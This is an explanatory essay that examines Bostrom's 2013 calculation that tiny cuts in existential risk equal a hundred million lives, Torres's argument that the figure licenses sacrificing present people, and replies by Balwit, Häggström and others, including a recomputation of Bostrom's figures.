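# Émile Torres and Nick Bostrom's claim about one millionth of one percentage point of existential risk

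## What Bostrom wrote in 2013 and how the figure is calculated

An existential risk, in the sense that the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term in 2002, is a risk of humanity's early extinction, or of the permanent and drastic loss of its potential for a good future. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), an article for the journal Global Policy, Bostrom calculated that lowering this risk by one millionth of one percentage point is worth at least as much as a hundred million human lives. Émile Torres, a philosopher who once shared much of Bostrom's outlook and later turned against it, reads that figure, and a far larger one in the same paragraph, as licensing the neglect or even the sacrifice of people alive now. Bostrom's defenders answer that the figure only ranks ways of doing good and permits nobody to harm anyone. (Torres uses they/them pronouns and signed their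 early texts on the subject as Phil Torres.)

Many of those defenders belong to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Many also hold some form of longtermism, which Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad define in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025) as, roughly, the view that making the very distant future go better is "a key moral priority". Strong longtermism is the view that it is the most important one.

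The calculation uses a concept from decision theory called expected value, which is the sum of the values of an action's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of rescuing fifty people has an expected value of five lives, although the attempt would save either fifty people or none. Bostrom's hundred million lives are also an expected value. A cut in risk of the size he describes would make no difference in 99,999,999 cases out of a hundred million and would save the whole human future in the remaining case.

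### The hundred million lives

Bostrom builds on a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who in 1984 asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit supposed that most people see the greater difference between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because killing everyone would end human history, which could otherwise run for another billion years.

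Bostrom takes over the billion years and adds a population. At least a billion people, he assumes, could live on Earth sustainably. A billion people over a billion years live 10¹⁸ years between them, and at about 100 years a life that makes 10¹⁶ lives, or ten thousand trillion. One millionth is 10⁻⁶ and one percentage point is 10⁻², so the cut in risk is 10⁻⁸, one in a hundred million. Then:

10¹⁶ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives

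The result is a hundred million lives, or in Bostrom's words "at least a hundred times the value of a million human lives". People who summarise the passage as saying that reducing the risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth more than a million lives understate his figure by a factor of a hundred.

The cut is in percentage points, so an existential risk of 20% would fall to 19.999999%. A cut of a millionth of one per cent *of the risk* would be smaller. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, multiplies the same inputs and gets the same product, but adds that the risk has to be the total over the whole billion years, and therefore calls the claim misleading, though not strictly false.

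Bostrom first gives 10¹⁶ as the number of lives that people could live on Earth. Two paragraphs later, he treats it as a lower bound on the *expected* loss from a catastrophe. That step depends on how likely a humanity that escapes catastrophe is to last the billion years at that population, and Bostrom gives no probability for the Earthbound case. Presumably he thinks the chance of much larger futures more than makes up for any shortfall, since he calls this his most conservative estimate and points out that it leaves out space colonization and minds running on computers.

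### The larger figure beside it

Bostrom's other estimates include space settlement and emulated minds, which are human brains reproduced in software. If humans spread through the part of the universe they could reach, and one star in a thousand had a planet that could house a billion people for a billion years, he gets at least 10³⁴ years of biological human life. For emulated minds he gets 10⁵⁴ years. The second figure is larger because of how efficient he assumes computers would be. He assumes that a star can power 10⁴² operations a second and that emulating a brain takes 10¹⁷, so one star could run 10²⁵ brains at once. Over the five billion years that an average star lasts, those brains would have about 5 × 10³⁴ years of experience, which is more than his figure for biological humans across the reachable universe.

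At 100 years per life, 10⁵⁴ years is 10⁵² lives. Bostrom then assumes that this estimate has only a 1% chance of being right and that the risk falls by only "one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point". He writes that this reduction is still worth "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives".

Bostrom's arithmetic is wrong here. A 1% chance of 10⁵² lives gives an expected 10⁵⁰ lives. A billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻², or 10⁻²⁰, so the product is 10³⁰ lives. Bostrom's stated figure, a hundred billion times a billion, is 10²⁰, which understates the result by a factor of ten billion. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed the discrepancy and asked what they had missed, in a thread titled *help me understand this expected value calculation*. Someone else wondered whether Bostrom meant the old British billion, a million million,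 but the figures still don't match, because the inputs then give 10²⁴ lives and the stated result becomes 10²⁶. The preprint that Bostrom dated 2012 has the same numbers, so the error predates the journal version.

The error weakens Bostrom's case, so correcting it makes the disproportion larger. Torres's 2021 *Current Affairs* article, "The Dangerous Ideas of 'Longtermism' and 'Existential Risk'", quotes the sentence as originally printed, next to a similar one by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill.

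The "million lives" in loose summaries of Bostrom may come from a similar sentence in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), where Greaves and MacAskill cite Bostrom but assume a much smaller future. They suppose that humanity lasts a million years, about as long as a typical mammal species, with ten billion lives a century. This gives 10¹⁴ lives, so reducing the near-term risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point is equivalent to saving one million lives. They call 10¹⁴ their restricted estimate and believe the figure is at least 10²⁴.

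| Sentence | Future lives | Chance applied | Cut in risk | Correct product | Product as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, people on Earth only | 10¹⁶ | none | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁸ | 10⁸ |
| Bostrom, emulated minds | 10⁵² | 1% | 10⁻²⁰ | 10³⁰ | 10²⁰ |
| Greaves and MacAskill, restricted estimate | 10¹⁴ | none | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁶ | 10⁶ |
| Greaves and MacAskill, main estimate | 10²⁴ | none | 10⁻⁸ | 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁶ |

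Greaves and MacAskill also distinguish axiological claims, about how good our options are, from deontic claims, about what we ought to do. They argue for the deontic claims separately, near the end of their paper. The dispute with Torres depends on this distinction. The sentence about a million lives is an axiological claim. It equates the value of two prospects but doesn't address what anyone may do to bring either about.

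### What the sum takes for granted

Before weighing future lives against present ones, Bostrom states his assumptions. He supposes that people's lives usually have significant positive value and that this value adds up, so two similar lives are worth twice as much as one. He also supposes that a life of a given length and quality has the same value whenever it takes place, and whether the person already exists or will exist only because of our choices. Together these assumptions come close to total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize the sum of well-being, giving people who could be created the same weight as those who already exist. Bostrom later describes this part of the article as written from the perspective of utilitarianism, with several simplifying assumptions.

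The last supposition, about people who do not exist yet, accounts for nearly all of the figure. For the roughly eight billion people now alive, a cut of 10⁻⁸ in the risk of their all dying is worth about 80 lives. The other 99,999,920 lives are those of people not yet conceived.

Bostrom does not argue for these suppositions. He says that he will not try to settle which theory of value is correct, and offers them as "a simplified version of one important class of normative theories", which one could relax or complicate. The hundred million therefore depends on the theory, and someone who rejects the theory can accept the arithmetic without accepting the conclusion. Still, Bostrom plainly takes the theory seriously, because the practical advice in the article relies on it.

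### What Bostrom concludes from it

After the two calculations, Bostrom writes, "One might consequently argue" that even the tiniest reduction of existential risk has a greater expected value than any "ordinary" good, such as the direct benefit of saving a billion lives. The conservative estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives doesn't support this claim. On that estimate, reducing the risk by a millionth of a percentage point saves an expected hundred million lives, a tenth of the billion, and reducing it by 10⁻¹⁶ saves an expected one life. The claim requires the larger estimates, which include space colonies or emulated minds.

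Bostrom also makes a point that gets less attention, which is that saving a billion lives would change the total amount of existential risk, for better or worse. He holds that this side effect almost certainly matters more than the direct benefit. On this reasoning, whether saving them is good or bad depends mainly on how it affects humanity's odds of survival.

Bostrom says in the article's tenth footnote, attached to that sentence, that theories that add up value across people have important unresolved problems, particularly with infinite values and extremely small chances, and that he will not discuss them. These problems are too relevant to leave to a footnote, since the calculation on the same page multiplies 10⁵² lives by a chance of one in 10²⁰.

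Bostrom recommends a rule he calls maxipok, which is to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. The rule applies only when we act out of "an impersonal concern for humankind as a whole", which leaves out what people do as parents, friends or citizens with particular duties. He calls it "at best" a rule of thumb, without absolute validity, because there are clearly other moral ends than preventing existential catastrophe. It is meant to help altruists set priorities. In this context he writes that altruism is too scarce for us to "fritter it away" on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy", the remark that has annoyed critics most. Its tone is dismissive, but it is about how to use generosity that people are free to direct as they like.

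Even for that purpose, maxipok can go wrong. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an article from the research organisation Forethought that criticises the rule from a longtermist position, gives the example of a world government that would cut the risk of extinction by bioterrorism from 1% to zero but make civilisation 5% worse at all future times. Humanity can expect 99% of the value of a good future without the government, and 95% with it. Maxipok still favours the government, because it considers only the chance of avoiding catastrophe. Bostrom has conceded a similar point, writing that the concept of existential risk is less useful where likely futures range continuously from bad to good rather than falling into two sharply separate groups.

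### Other moral outlooks

Later in the article Bostrom asks whether people who are not utilitarians should care about existential risk, and concludes that many should. He quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who thinks we owe some loyalty to the future of humanity as a vast shared project, and whose argument does not depend on the number of future lives. Bostrom adds that a catastrophe would frustrate many strong preferences, that most of the world's population would probably favour preventing one on reflection, and that we may have duties as custodians of what our ancestors handed down. None of these considerations yields a hundred million lives, or any other number. Bostrom accepts this, and says that how bad a catastrophe is and how much priority it deserves may vary substantially between moral theories. In a note he mentions the philosopher James Lenman, who holds that it hardly matters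 when humankind goes extinct, provided it is not too soon.

One argument in this part bears directly on the charge Torres later made. Bostrom writes that if we feel confident that a small genocide is wrong, and that a large one is no less wrong, we might conjecture that killing everyone is also wrong. He treats the wrongness of genocide as something we know without calculation. This falls short of a side constraint, which is a moral limit, such as a ban on killing innocent people, that holds even when breaking it would do more good. Bostrom does not consider cases where a smaller crime would lower the risk of a larger one.

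Bostrom discusses near-term harms elsewhere in the article. In a passage on using resources efficiently over cosmic time, he says that "a temporary dip in short-term welfare" might be well worth it for a slightly more efficient realisation of humanity's potential. Near the end, he warns that people could use speculative talk of existential risk to excuse self-serving aggression, oppressive security bureaucracies or restrictions on civil liberties. The objection he states is that such conduct could easily increase existential risk on balance, though his wording suggests that he also dislikes it for its own sake.

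## How Torres gets from the figure to the sacrifice of present people

Torres once argued for the view they later criticized, and their earlier writing approvingly cited Bostrom's claim that reducing existential risk should take priority over other ways of helping humanity. In 2017 they published *Morality, Foresight, and Human Flourishing*, an introduction to existential risks, and they were a visiting researcher for some months at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. By 19 October 2021, when the magazine Aeon published their essay *Why Longtermism Is the World's Most Dangerous Secular Credo*, Torres was calling themselves a former longtermist.

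Torres still cared about the distant future. Soon afterwards, in *A Harmful Idea*, Torres replied to a critic, Avital Balwit of Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and accepted the word "longtermist" for themselves, "but not the sort that could provide reasons to nuke Germany". In *Current Affairs* that July, Torres had written that people matter equally whenever they live, and that we should make sacrifices for future generations as we do for the poor through charity. Torres objects to giving people who may never exist the same weight as people who do, and fears what someone who believed Bostrom's figure might do for the sake of those possible people.

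### Which of Bostrom's sentences Torres quotes

Torres usually quotes Bostrom's larger figure, which includes emulated minds, rather than the sentence about a millionth of a percentage point. The larger figure already appears in *Were the Great Tragedies of History "Mere Ripples"?*, a short book that readers were discussing by March 2021. The title comes from an early paper in which Bostrom wrote that the world wars and the great epidemics, though tragic for the people immediately affected, were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". He reasoned that they had not significantly changed the total of human suffering or happiness, or determined the long-term fate of the species.

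In the book, Torres asks readers to imagine sitting in front of two red buttons. The first saves a billion people from being electrocuted, and the second lowers the probability of an existential catastrophe by an almost negligible amount. Torres quotes Bostrom's larger figure and concludes that, on Bostrom's view, anyone who failed to press the second button would be a moral monster. Torres's own wording of the resulting advice is "Sacrifice those people!"

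Torres makes two slips here. First, they turn Bostrom's 10⁵⁴ years of simulated experience, which come to 10⁵² lives, into 10⁵⁴ people, inflating the population a hundredfold. Second, they read the billionth of a billionth of a percentage point as the chance that the simulated future comes about. Bostrom puts that chance at 1%, and the tiny number is the size of the cut in risk. The second slip is more unfair to Bostrom, because it implies that he would abandon a billion people for a future he considers almost impossible. Neither slip changes which button saves more lives in expectation. Even if the simulated future had a chance of only 10⁻²⁰ and the risk-reducing button cut the risk by only 10⁻²⁰, the expected gain would be 10⁵² × 10⁻²⁰ × 10⁻²⁰, or 10¹² lives, a thousand times the billion people on the other button.

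The *Current Affairs* article repeats the larger figure, with the first slip but not the second. It also includes a sentence about a millionth of a percentage point, which Torres takes from Greaves and MacAskill, not Bostrom. Torres uses that sentence to set up a second choice between two buttons. One saves a million living people, and the other slightly raises the probability that 10¹⁴ people will come to exist. Torres says that Greaves and MacAskill would have to flip a coin, since they treat the two as equal in value. Bostrom's numbers favor future people more heavily, so Torres concludes that in his case "the morally right thing is obviously to sacrifice billions of living human beings".

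Torres quotes the larger figure again in the Aeon essay and paraphrases it in *A Harmful Idea*, where they write that minuscule reductions in risk are supposed to equal saving billions of actual people. Bostrom's sentence about the millionth does not appear in either piece or in *Current Affairs*. I think this choice somewhat weakens Torres's argument, because a reader who finds simulated minds absurd can dismiss the larger figure as science fiction, whereas the figure of a hundred million lives assumes only that people go on living on Earth.

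### The president and the doomsday weapon

Torres brings in the claim about a million lives through Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician. In *Here Be Dragons* (2016), Häggström recalls Bostrom's conclusion that a minuscule cut in existential risk can matter more than saving a million people. He finds no flaw in the reasoning and is inclined to accept it in the abstract. But he feels "extremely uneasy" about politicians taking it literally as a guide to policy, because it reminds him of the saying that you can't make an omelette without breaking eggs, which people have used to excuse genocide on the way to utopia.

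Torres then imagines the head of the CIA giving the US president credible evidence that a lunatic somewhere in Germany is building a doomsday weapon to wipe out humanity. The man has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding, and nobody knows his identity or exact location. A president who accepted Bostrom's argument and did the arithmetic might decide to launch a full-scale nuclear attack and kill everyone in Germany.

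On Bostrom's conservative estimate the arithmetic is short:

10¹⁶ lives × 10⁻⁶ = 10¹⁰ lives

The attack kills about 80 million people, but stopping the lunatic saves ten billion lives in expectation, about 125 times as many. If his chance of success were only one in 125 million, the expected lives saved would still equal the deaths. By this calculation, even a threat the size of Bostrom's millionth of a percentage point, or one in a hundred million, would be enough to justify the attack.

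Nearly all the lives in this calculation belong to future people. If the president counted only the roughly eight billion people now alive, a one-in-a-million threat would put 8,000 lives at stake in expectation, and the attack would kill ten thousand times as many. The lunatic would need about a 1% chance of success before the attack saved as many lives in expectation as it took. Anyone who decides purely by adding up lives, longtermist or not, will face some version of this problem at a high enough probability. Bostrom's numbers lower that probability from one in 100 to one in 125 million, and threats that unlikely are much easier to find or make up.

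Häggström says the president might hold back because annihilating Germany would damage international stability, and could easily add more than one in a million to the risk of a war that ends humanity. By the same calculation, the attack would then be wrong. But he doubts that we can trust world leaders to grasp such points. In the end he gives up total utilitarianism and accepts an absolute limit, writing that "there are things that you simply cannot do", however much future value is at stake.

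Torres quoted Häggström's scenario at length in a 2020 paper and reported his reservations and final position. Torres commented that others might not follow him, especially if they judged matters from the point of view of the universe. The version in *Current Affairs* is looser. It omits Germany and says Häggström worried about leaders who equate tiny cuts in risk with saving "billions" of people, although his figure was a million. Torres used the German example again in the Aeon essay, and Häggström has since complained about how Torres uses his work.

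### The steps of the argument

Torres never sets the inference out formally. Put in order, it goes something like this:

1. A life has the same value whether it takes place now or in the far future, and whether or not the person already exists.
2. The future could hold so many lives that a minuscule cut in existential risk has more expected value than saving a billion people.
3. The right thing to do is whatever has the greatest expected value.
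4. So anyone who has to choose should make the cut and let the billion die.
5. When this much is at stake, no means are off limits, and killing people is no different from failing to save them.
6. So a leader may kill vast numbers of people to lower the risk slightly.

Bostrom assumes one of the first two steps and calculates the other. Torres adds the third, which turns Bostrom's claim about value into a claim about what people must do, and supports it only with the word "obviously". Bostrom does not go that far, and he offers even maxipok only as a rule of thumb.

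The fifth step needs the most support. Torres puts it as a question in *Current Affairs*: if the ends justify the means, and the end is a utopia with 10⁵⁸ simulated inhabitants, "would any means be off-limits?" They acknowledge that some longtermists have proposed constraints on what we may do for the far future. In response they cite Bostrom, who by Torres's account has argued for keeping pre-emptive violence and global surveillance as options. That is some evidence that Bostrom's limits are looser than most people's. But a pre-emptive strike is normally aimed at whoever poses the threat, which is far less extreme than destroying a country to reach one man, and many people who firmly oppose killing the innocent would allow some such strikes.

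Torres could reach nearly the same conclusion with a weaker fifth step. Many people who believe in side constraints think we may violate them when the alternative is bad enough. They might set the threshold so that one may kill an innocent person to save a million people, but not to save five. If future lives count in full, a one-in-a-million threat to 10¹⁶ of them will pass almost any such threshold. Only someone who thinks the constraint is absolute, as Häggström does, or that merely possible people don't count towards the threshold, can avoid the conclusion.

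In *A Harmful Idea*, Torres imagines that Joey hides a nuclear bomb in Manhattan, set to go off in a thousand years and kill a million people, while Suzy invents a technology that will prevent a million people from being born in a thousand years. If only the impersonal total of well-being matters, the two have done equal damage, so anyone prepared to torture Joey to stop him should be prepared to torture Suzy as well. Torres thinks that torturing Suzy would be wrong even if torturing Joey were not. The example shows that anyone who counts the unborn equally must accept the same harm to prevent lost births as they already accept to prevent mass death. It does not show that longtermists approve of torture.

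Torres also makes an argument, separate from the six steps, about what people do with an idea once they believe it. Torres cites the philosopher Thomas Nagel on how appeals to a greater good can excuse killing. In *War and Massacre* (1972), written during the Vietnam War, Nagel warned that once people start weighing such acts against utility and the national interest, the usual hopes for future freedom and prosperity will be available to soothe the consciences of those who have burned children to death. Longtermism offers a greater good than any nation ever has, and Torres fears that it will give people a "moral excuse" for atrocities. This argument is a prediction about behaviour. It requires only that powerful people misuse the figure, even if the fifth step is false and no philosopher has endorsed it. Torres supports the prediction mainly with Häggström's example of an imaginary president,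 which shows how someone could reason from the figure to mass killing but not how likely anyone is to do so.

### Leaving people unhelped and killing them

Torres uses "sacrifice" for both the buttons and Germany, but the cases are different. Whoever presses the second button fails to rescue a billion people from a danger that somebody or something else created, whereas the president kills 80 million people who were in no particular danger. Torres does not distinguish between the two kinds of case in *A Harmful Idea*, which lists nuclear first strikes, a global surveillance system and a tendency to ignore climate change as consequences of taking Bostrom's view seriously. The first two are things governments would do to people, while the third is a failure to help them.

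A trolley case in the same reply falls somewhere in between. A runaway trolley is heading down an empty track. If it continues, five people who might have been born never will be, for complicated causal reasons. Throwing the switch diverts it onto a track where it kills one living person. Torres supposes that Nick Beckstead, a longtermist philosopher, would "apparently" throw the switch. This would be killing, though of a kind that many people accept when the five on the other track are living people. Torres infers Beckstead's answer from his view of value. As with Bostrom, that view alone doesn't settle the answer, because Beckstead could hold that five future lives are worth more than one present life and still think it wrong to kill for them.

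Torres has much better evidence for neglect. Bostrom wrote that altruists should not "fritter" their generosity away on less effective projects, and in *Current Affairs* Torres shows what this could mean for particular people. In one example, the choice is between lifting a billion people out of extreme poverty and benefiting a minute fraction, 10⁻¹³, of the 10²³ people who might live in our galactic supercluster. That fraction is ten billion people, ten times as many as would be lifted out of poverty, so the comparison favors the far future. Torres also quotes Greaves and MacAskill as writing that, in evaluating actions, we can often "simply ignore" the effects of the first hundred or even thousand years, and use them mainly to break ties.

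Their estimate for spending on AI safety is the closest real case to the second button. Torres reports that, if 10²⁴ people could exist in the future, they value every $100 spent on making superintelligent AI safe as much as saving a trillion lives. That implies that each $100 cuts the risk by 10⁻¹². On the restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ future people, the same $100 would still be worth a hundred lives, far more than any charity could save by distributing mosquito nets. A donor who believed these numbers and cared only about total value would stop buying nets. This would not directly kill anyone, but some people who would have slept under those nets would die of malaria.

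Torres extends the point to climate change and to poor countries generally. They write that if warming killed billions of people but left enough of civilisation to recover, a longtermist would have no reason to be "too concerned". This is an overstatement, because a disaster on that scale could easily affect humanity's long-run prospects, and the billions of deaths would count in the total too. Torres's example about poor countries is harder to dismiss. In his 2013 dissertation, Beckstead wrote that saving a life in a rich country now seemed to him substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because rich countries innovate more and their workers produce more. On this reasoning, effects on the far future help determine which living people to save, and people who are already better off get priority.

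### Singer's partial agreement and later versions

The philosopher Peter Singer, whose work on duties to the distant poor helped inspire effective altruism, shares some of Torres's unease. In *The Most Good You Can Do* (2015), he called Bostrom's remark about frittering altruism away "harsh language" for donations to the global poor. He later credited Torres with pointing out that longtermism can shrink present problems "to almost nothing", while "providing a rationale for doing almost anything" to help humanity survive long enough to spread beyond Earth. Torres quotes this sentence as support in *A Harmful Idea*, and it does cover both neglect and harm. But Singer exempts extinction from the problems longtermism shrinks, and he says only that longtermism can provide a rationale for terrible acts, which is a weaker claim than saying it requires them.

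In June 2023 Torres widened their criticism in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, which grouped longtermism with effective altruism, transhumanism and four related movements under the acronym TESCREAL. The writer R. U. Sirius interviewed Torres about it, and in *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?* quotes a Truthdig article in which Torres repeats Bostrom's larger figure, this time correctly, as 10⁵² digital lifetimes. That August Torres took up the historical side of the argument in Truthdig, writing that the march to utopia can leave "a trail of destruction in its wake".

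Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru then applied the critique to the companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most kinds of thinking. Their 2024 paper, which Gebru's research institute, DAIR, summarises in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, traces the values behind that effort to the twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics movement. The harm they have in mind no longer depends on a hypothetical president, because the companies and their products already exist.

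Other critics have also used the button example. An essay from global dis:connect, a research centre in Munich, quotes Bostrom's larger figure beside a similar choice, in which one option saves nobody today but slightly lowers the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI. Its author writes that expected utility "overwhelmingly" demands that option. The essay objects to neglecting present people, an objection that relies on only the first four steps of Torres's argument.

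## The reply that the figure ranks priorities, and Torres's answer

People who reply to Torres usually accept Bostrom's calculation, at least for the sake of argument, but reject the conclusion Torres draws from it. On their priority reading, the figure is a way to rank uses of spare altruistic effort by how much good they do. On Torres's sacrifice reading, it also justifies neglecting or harming people alive now. That conclusion requires the further premise that we may always do whatever has the most expected value, and Bostrom's article does not contain that premise.

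### Where side constraints block the step

A standard example from moral philosophy shows the gap. A surgeon has five patients who will die without new organs, and a healthy visitor whose organs would save all five. Most people agree that five survivors are better than one, and most also think the surgeon must not kill the visitor. These views are consistent because the first ranks outcomes, while the second is a side constraint against killing that rules out one way of reaching the better outcome. A consequentialist, who thinks that consequences alone settle whether an act is right, can't appeal to such a constraint.

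Replacing the five patients with 10¹⁶ future lives increases the number of lives at stake but doesn't supply the missing premise. So a constraint against killing can block the argument about Germany, but not the one about the two buttons. Anyone who thinks it wrong to leave the billion people unrescued needs another principle, such as a duty to help people in obvious danger.

Greaves and MacAskill accept that the gap exists. Unless one assumes consequentialism, they write, the claim about what we ought to do "does not immediately follow" from the claim about what is best. They bridge it with two premises:

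1. One ought to choose an option close to the best when a great deal of value is at stake, there are no serious side constraints, and the personal prerogatives are comparatively minor. (A prerogative is a permission to favour oneself or one's family over the greater good.)
2. The most important decisions people face today are like that.

The first premise does not apply to acts that break a serious constraint. They say the premise is compatible with an absolute ban on torture, and someone who accepted that ban would torture neither Joey nor Suzy in Torres's example. The clearest cases they have in mind are decisions about how to spend money already set aside for altruism and which career to choose.

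In a footnote on atrocities, they ask whether strong longtermism justifies the guillotine if the French Revolution had good long-term consequences. They think not, partly because constraints this serious may be absolute or nearly so, and partly because some other option will almost always achieve about as much long-term good without the violation. France could have become a liberal democracy without the Terror. The second reason depends on what alternatives history happens to offer, and "almost always" allows exceptions. If the Terror had been the only way, only the first reason would still apply.

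Andreas Mogensen, in *Staking our future*, rejects the principle that high stakes tend to make constraints and prerogatives insignificant, so that one ought simply to do what is best. *In Defense of Stakes Sensitivity* calls Greaves and MacAskill's version of the principle "extremely modest", since moderate deontologists, who believe in side constraints but not absolute ones, already let high stakes override even the most serious of them. This defence helps the case for donations but makes the Germany example harder to answer, because the more readily high stakes override constraints, the less those constraints protect anyone from a calculation involving 10¹⁶ lives.

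### Balwit's reply and Torres's comments

Balwit answered Torres on the Effective Altruism Forum after the Aeon essay came out. In *A Harmful Idea*, Torres reproduced about half of her reply with comments inserted, the first of which complained that she was defending her boss. She did work at the institute Bostrom ran, but that doesn't affect whether Torres quotes Bostrom correctly.

Balwit says Torres does not. Torres had quoted a sentence in which Bostrom gives the reduction of existential risk all of the top four places on a list of priorities, but left out its opening words, "For standard utilitarians". Balwit argues that Bostrom was exploring what one ethical theory implies, and that he isn't a consequentialist himself. Torres answers that the target was the view Bostrom sets out, whoever holds it, and that Peter Singer discusses "Bostrom's view" in the same way. Torres also couldn't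 find Bostrom disowning consequentialism in the papers Balwit cites for it.

Balwit is right about the quotation, because without the opening words a claim about utilitarians becomes advice to everyone. The cut also hurts Torres's own case, because a standard utilitarian does think we may do whatever has the best consequences, and the sacrifice reading needs that premise. Torres could have kept the words and argued that, for a utilitarian, Bostrom's numbers justify terrible acts. That charge would be serious, but it wouldn't apply to longtermists who hold some other moral theory.

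Each side is partly right about another omission. Torres had quoted Bostrom's quip that a disaster humanity could recover from is "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". Balwit points out that in the next sentence Bostrom suggests that perhaps we should regard both the collapse of civilisation and an existential catastrophe as "unimaginably bad". Torres replies that this phrase does "virtually zero work" in Bostrom's thought, while maxipok has a large influence on it. Torres is right about maxipok, since it ranks options only by the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. But readers who see only the quip will get the wrong idea of how Bostrom regards such disasters.

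Balwit objects too that Torres treats philosophy papers as "direct advice for everyday actions or policy". If we read other philosophers that way, she writes, we would worry about letting them near trolleys. Torres responds that existential risk studies has "an integral activist component". Its practitioners want to change the world, they have influenced Elon Musk, and the effective altruists who champion longtermism have some $46.1 billion in committed funding. (Balwit's figure for philanthropists engaged with longtermist ideas is about $20 billion, with roughly $200 million a year going to longtermist causes.)

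Torres has the stronger argument here. Bostrom published his calculation in a policy journal, along with a rule of thumb for action, and told readers elsewhere that most of them could probably help best by donating. However, advising people to donate is very different from advising them to bomb anyone, and Torres shows that people act on this literature without showing what they will do.

Balwit writes that longtermists set priorities at the margin. They ask where the next dollar or hour would do the most good, given what everyone else is already doing, rather than "where should all of society's resources go?" By her figures, philanthropists already give $5–9 billion a year to work on climate change, and governments and companies spend hundreds of billions, while nuclear security had no major funder at the time. A donor can therefore choose nuclear security and still want society to spend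 much more on the climate, which she thinks almost all longtermists want.

Torres's comments stop before this passage, but Torres addresses a milder version of it in Balwit's section on climate change. Torres denies ever having said that longtermists don't care about the climate, and welcomes their support for mitigation. Torres objects to Bostrom's stated view that people with finite resources shouldn't "fritter" them away on feel-good projects. Bostrom's passage fits Balwit's reading fairly well, since he complains there that unrestricted altruism is scarce.

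Comparing causes at the margin protects other causes less than it seems to, though. Normally a donor who keeps funding one cause uses up its best opportunities and eventually does better elsewhere. On Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate, $100 spent on AI safety is worth a hundred lives. If mosquito nets save a life for every $5,000, then $100 spent on nets is worth 0.02 lives. Work on AI safety would have to become five thousand times less productive before a donor using this calculation would choose nets, or fifty trillion times less productive on their main estimate.

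### Balwit on limits to harm, and Häggström's complaint

Later in her reply, Balwit asks whether longtermism could justify serious harm. She sets aside autocrats who would use it as a pretext, because they could use almost any ideology. She also sets aside acts that would damage the long-run future, because a longtermist has no reason to commit them. That leaves the sincere believer who understands the view and thinks it calls for something terrible. Balwit grants that utopian ideologies have led to some of the gravest atrocities in recent history, and she calls it an open question whether longtermism is more susceptible to this than other ideologies.

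She reassures readers partly by describing longtermists' character. They work to prevent nuclear war and engineered pandemics, many give regularly to charity, and a significant portion are vegetarian or vegan. This is weak evidence, because Torres is afraid of presidents and billionaires who adopt the figure, and how Oxford researchers behave is little guide to what those people would do.

Her other reasons are better. Bostrom was among the first longtermists to warn against simply following expected value, several papers treat pursuing tiny chances of enormous payoffs as a serious problem, and major longtermist organisations publish arguments against doing harm for good ends. Longtermists also give a lot of weight to moral uncertainty, which counts against extreme acts that are justified under only one moral theory. These restraints are real, but none of them follows from Bostrom's figure,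 so someone who takes up the figure without the surrounding literature doesn't get them.

Torres promised to address the second half of Balwit's post the following week. In August 2026 *A Harmful Idea* still ended its commentary with "I will return to the rest of this later" and had no link to a sequel. Torres seems never to have published one, and so never answered the part of the reply that deals most directly with sacrifice, although the *Current Affairs* article had raised the question of limits before Balwit wrote.

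That part also discusses Häggström. In Aeon, Torres had quoted Häggström's worry about Germany and remarked that he "perplexingly" tends to speak well of longtermism. Balwit doesn't find it perplexing that a supporter would raise the danger himself, and reports that Häggström resents the way Torres cherry-picked the passage. In December 2021 Häggström endorsed Balwit's reply on Twitter and accused Torres of "disingenuous cherrypicking". This is fair as a complaint about how Torres presents Häggström's overall view. In several articles Torres starts the quotation partway through a sentence, after Häggström has said how hard it is to find a flaw in Bostrom's reasoning. A page later in the book, Häggström repeats that he accepts Bostrom's conclusion as "an excellent pedagogical device".

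However, he hasn't withdrawn the worry. He combines Bostrom's ranking with an absolute limit, so he is a good counterexample to the idea that anyone who takes the figure seriously must accept the sacrifice.

### Bostrom on people who need help now

Bostrom addressed the question of neglect in his *Existential Risks FAQ* (2013), years before Torres's essays. He considers whether helping people in need today should come before work on existential risk. The "easy answer", he writes, is to do both, and it may also be the right one. He adds that the question depends on deep problems in moral philosophy on which there is no consensus. He thinks that, on widely but not universally accepted assumptions, reducing existential risk "by means of deontologically permissible methods" is a dominant moral priority.

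Those last few words limit the priority to methods that break no moral rule, and *A Harmful Idea* does not mention them. They are good evidence for the priority reading, since Bostrom wrote them in the same year as the article and in answer to almost the same question. But they don't show which methods he considers permissible, and if Torres reads him correctly, those may include some pre-emptive violence.

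Bostrom is less reassuring about neglect. "Both" leaves open how much of each, and "dominant" suggests an unequal split. He guesses that extra money for mapping asteroids might do more expected good than conventional philanthropy, though he doubts it is the best way to reduce existential risk. He hedges this guess because ordinary charity also affects existential risk, for instance by changing the chance of war.

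Bostrom also gets the calculation wrong in the FAQ. He writes that a cut in risk of one millionth of one percentage point is worth "at least ten times the value of a billion human lives", or 10¹⁰ lives, which is a hundred times the figure in the article. He seems to have multiplied 10¹⁶ by one millionth and forgotten to divide by 100 for the percentage point. The correct figure is 10⁸ lives, so if humanity never leaves Earth, such a cut is worth less than saving a billion people, whereas the FAQ's figure would make it worth more.

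### The Germany case

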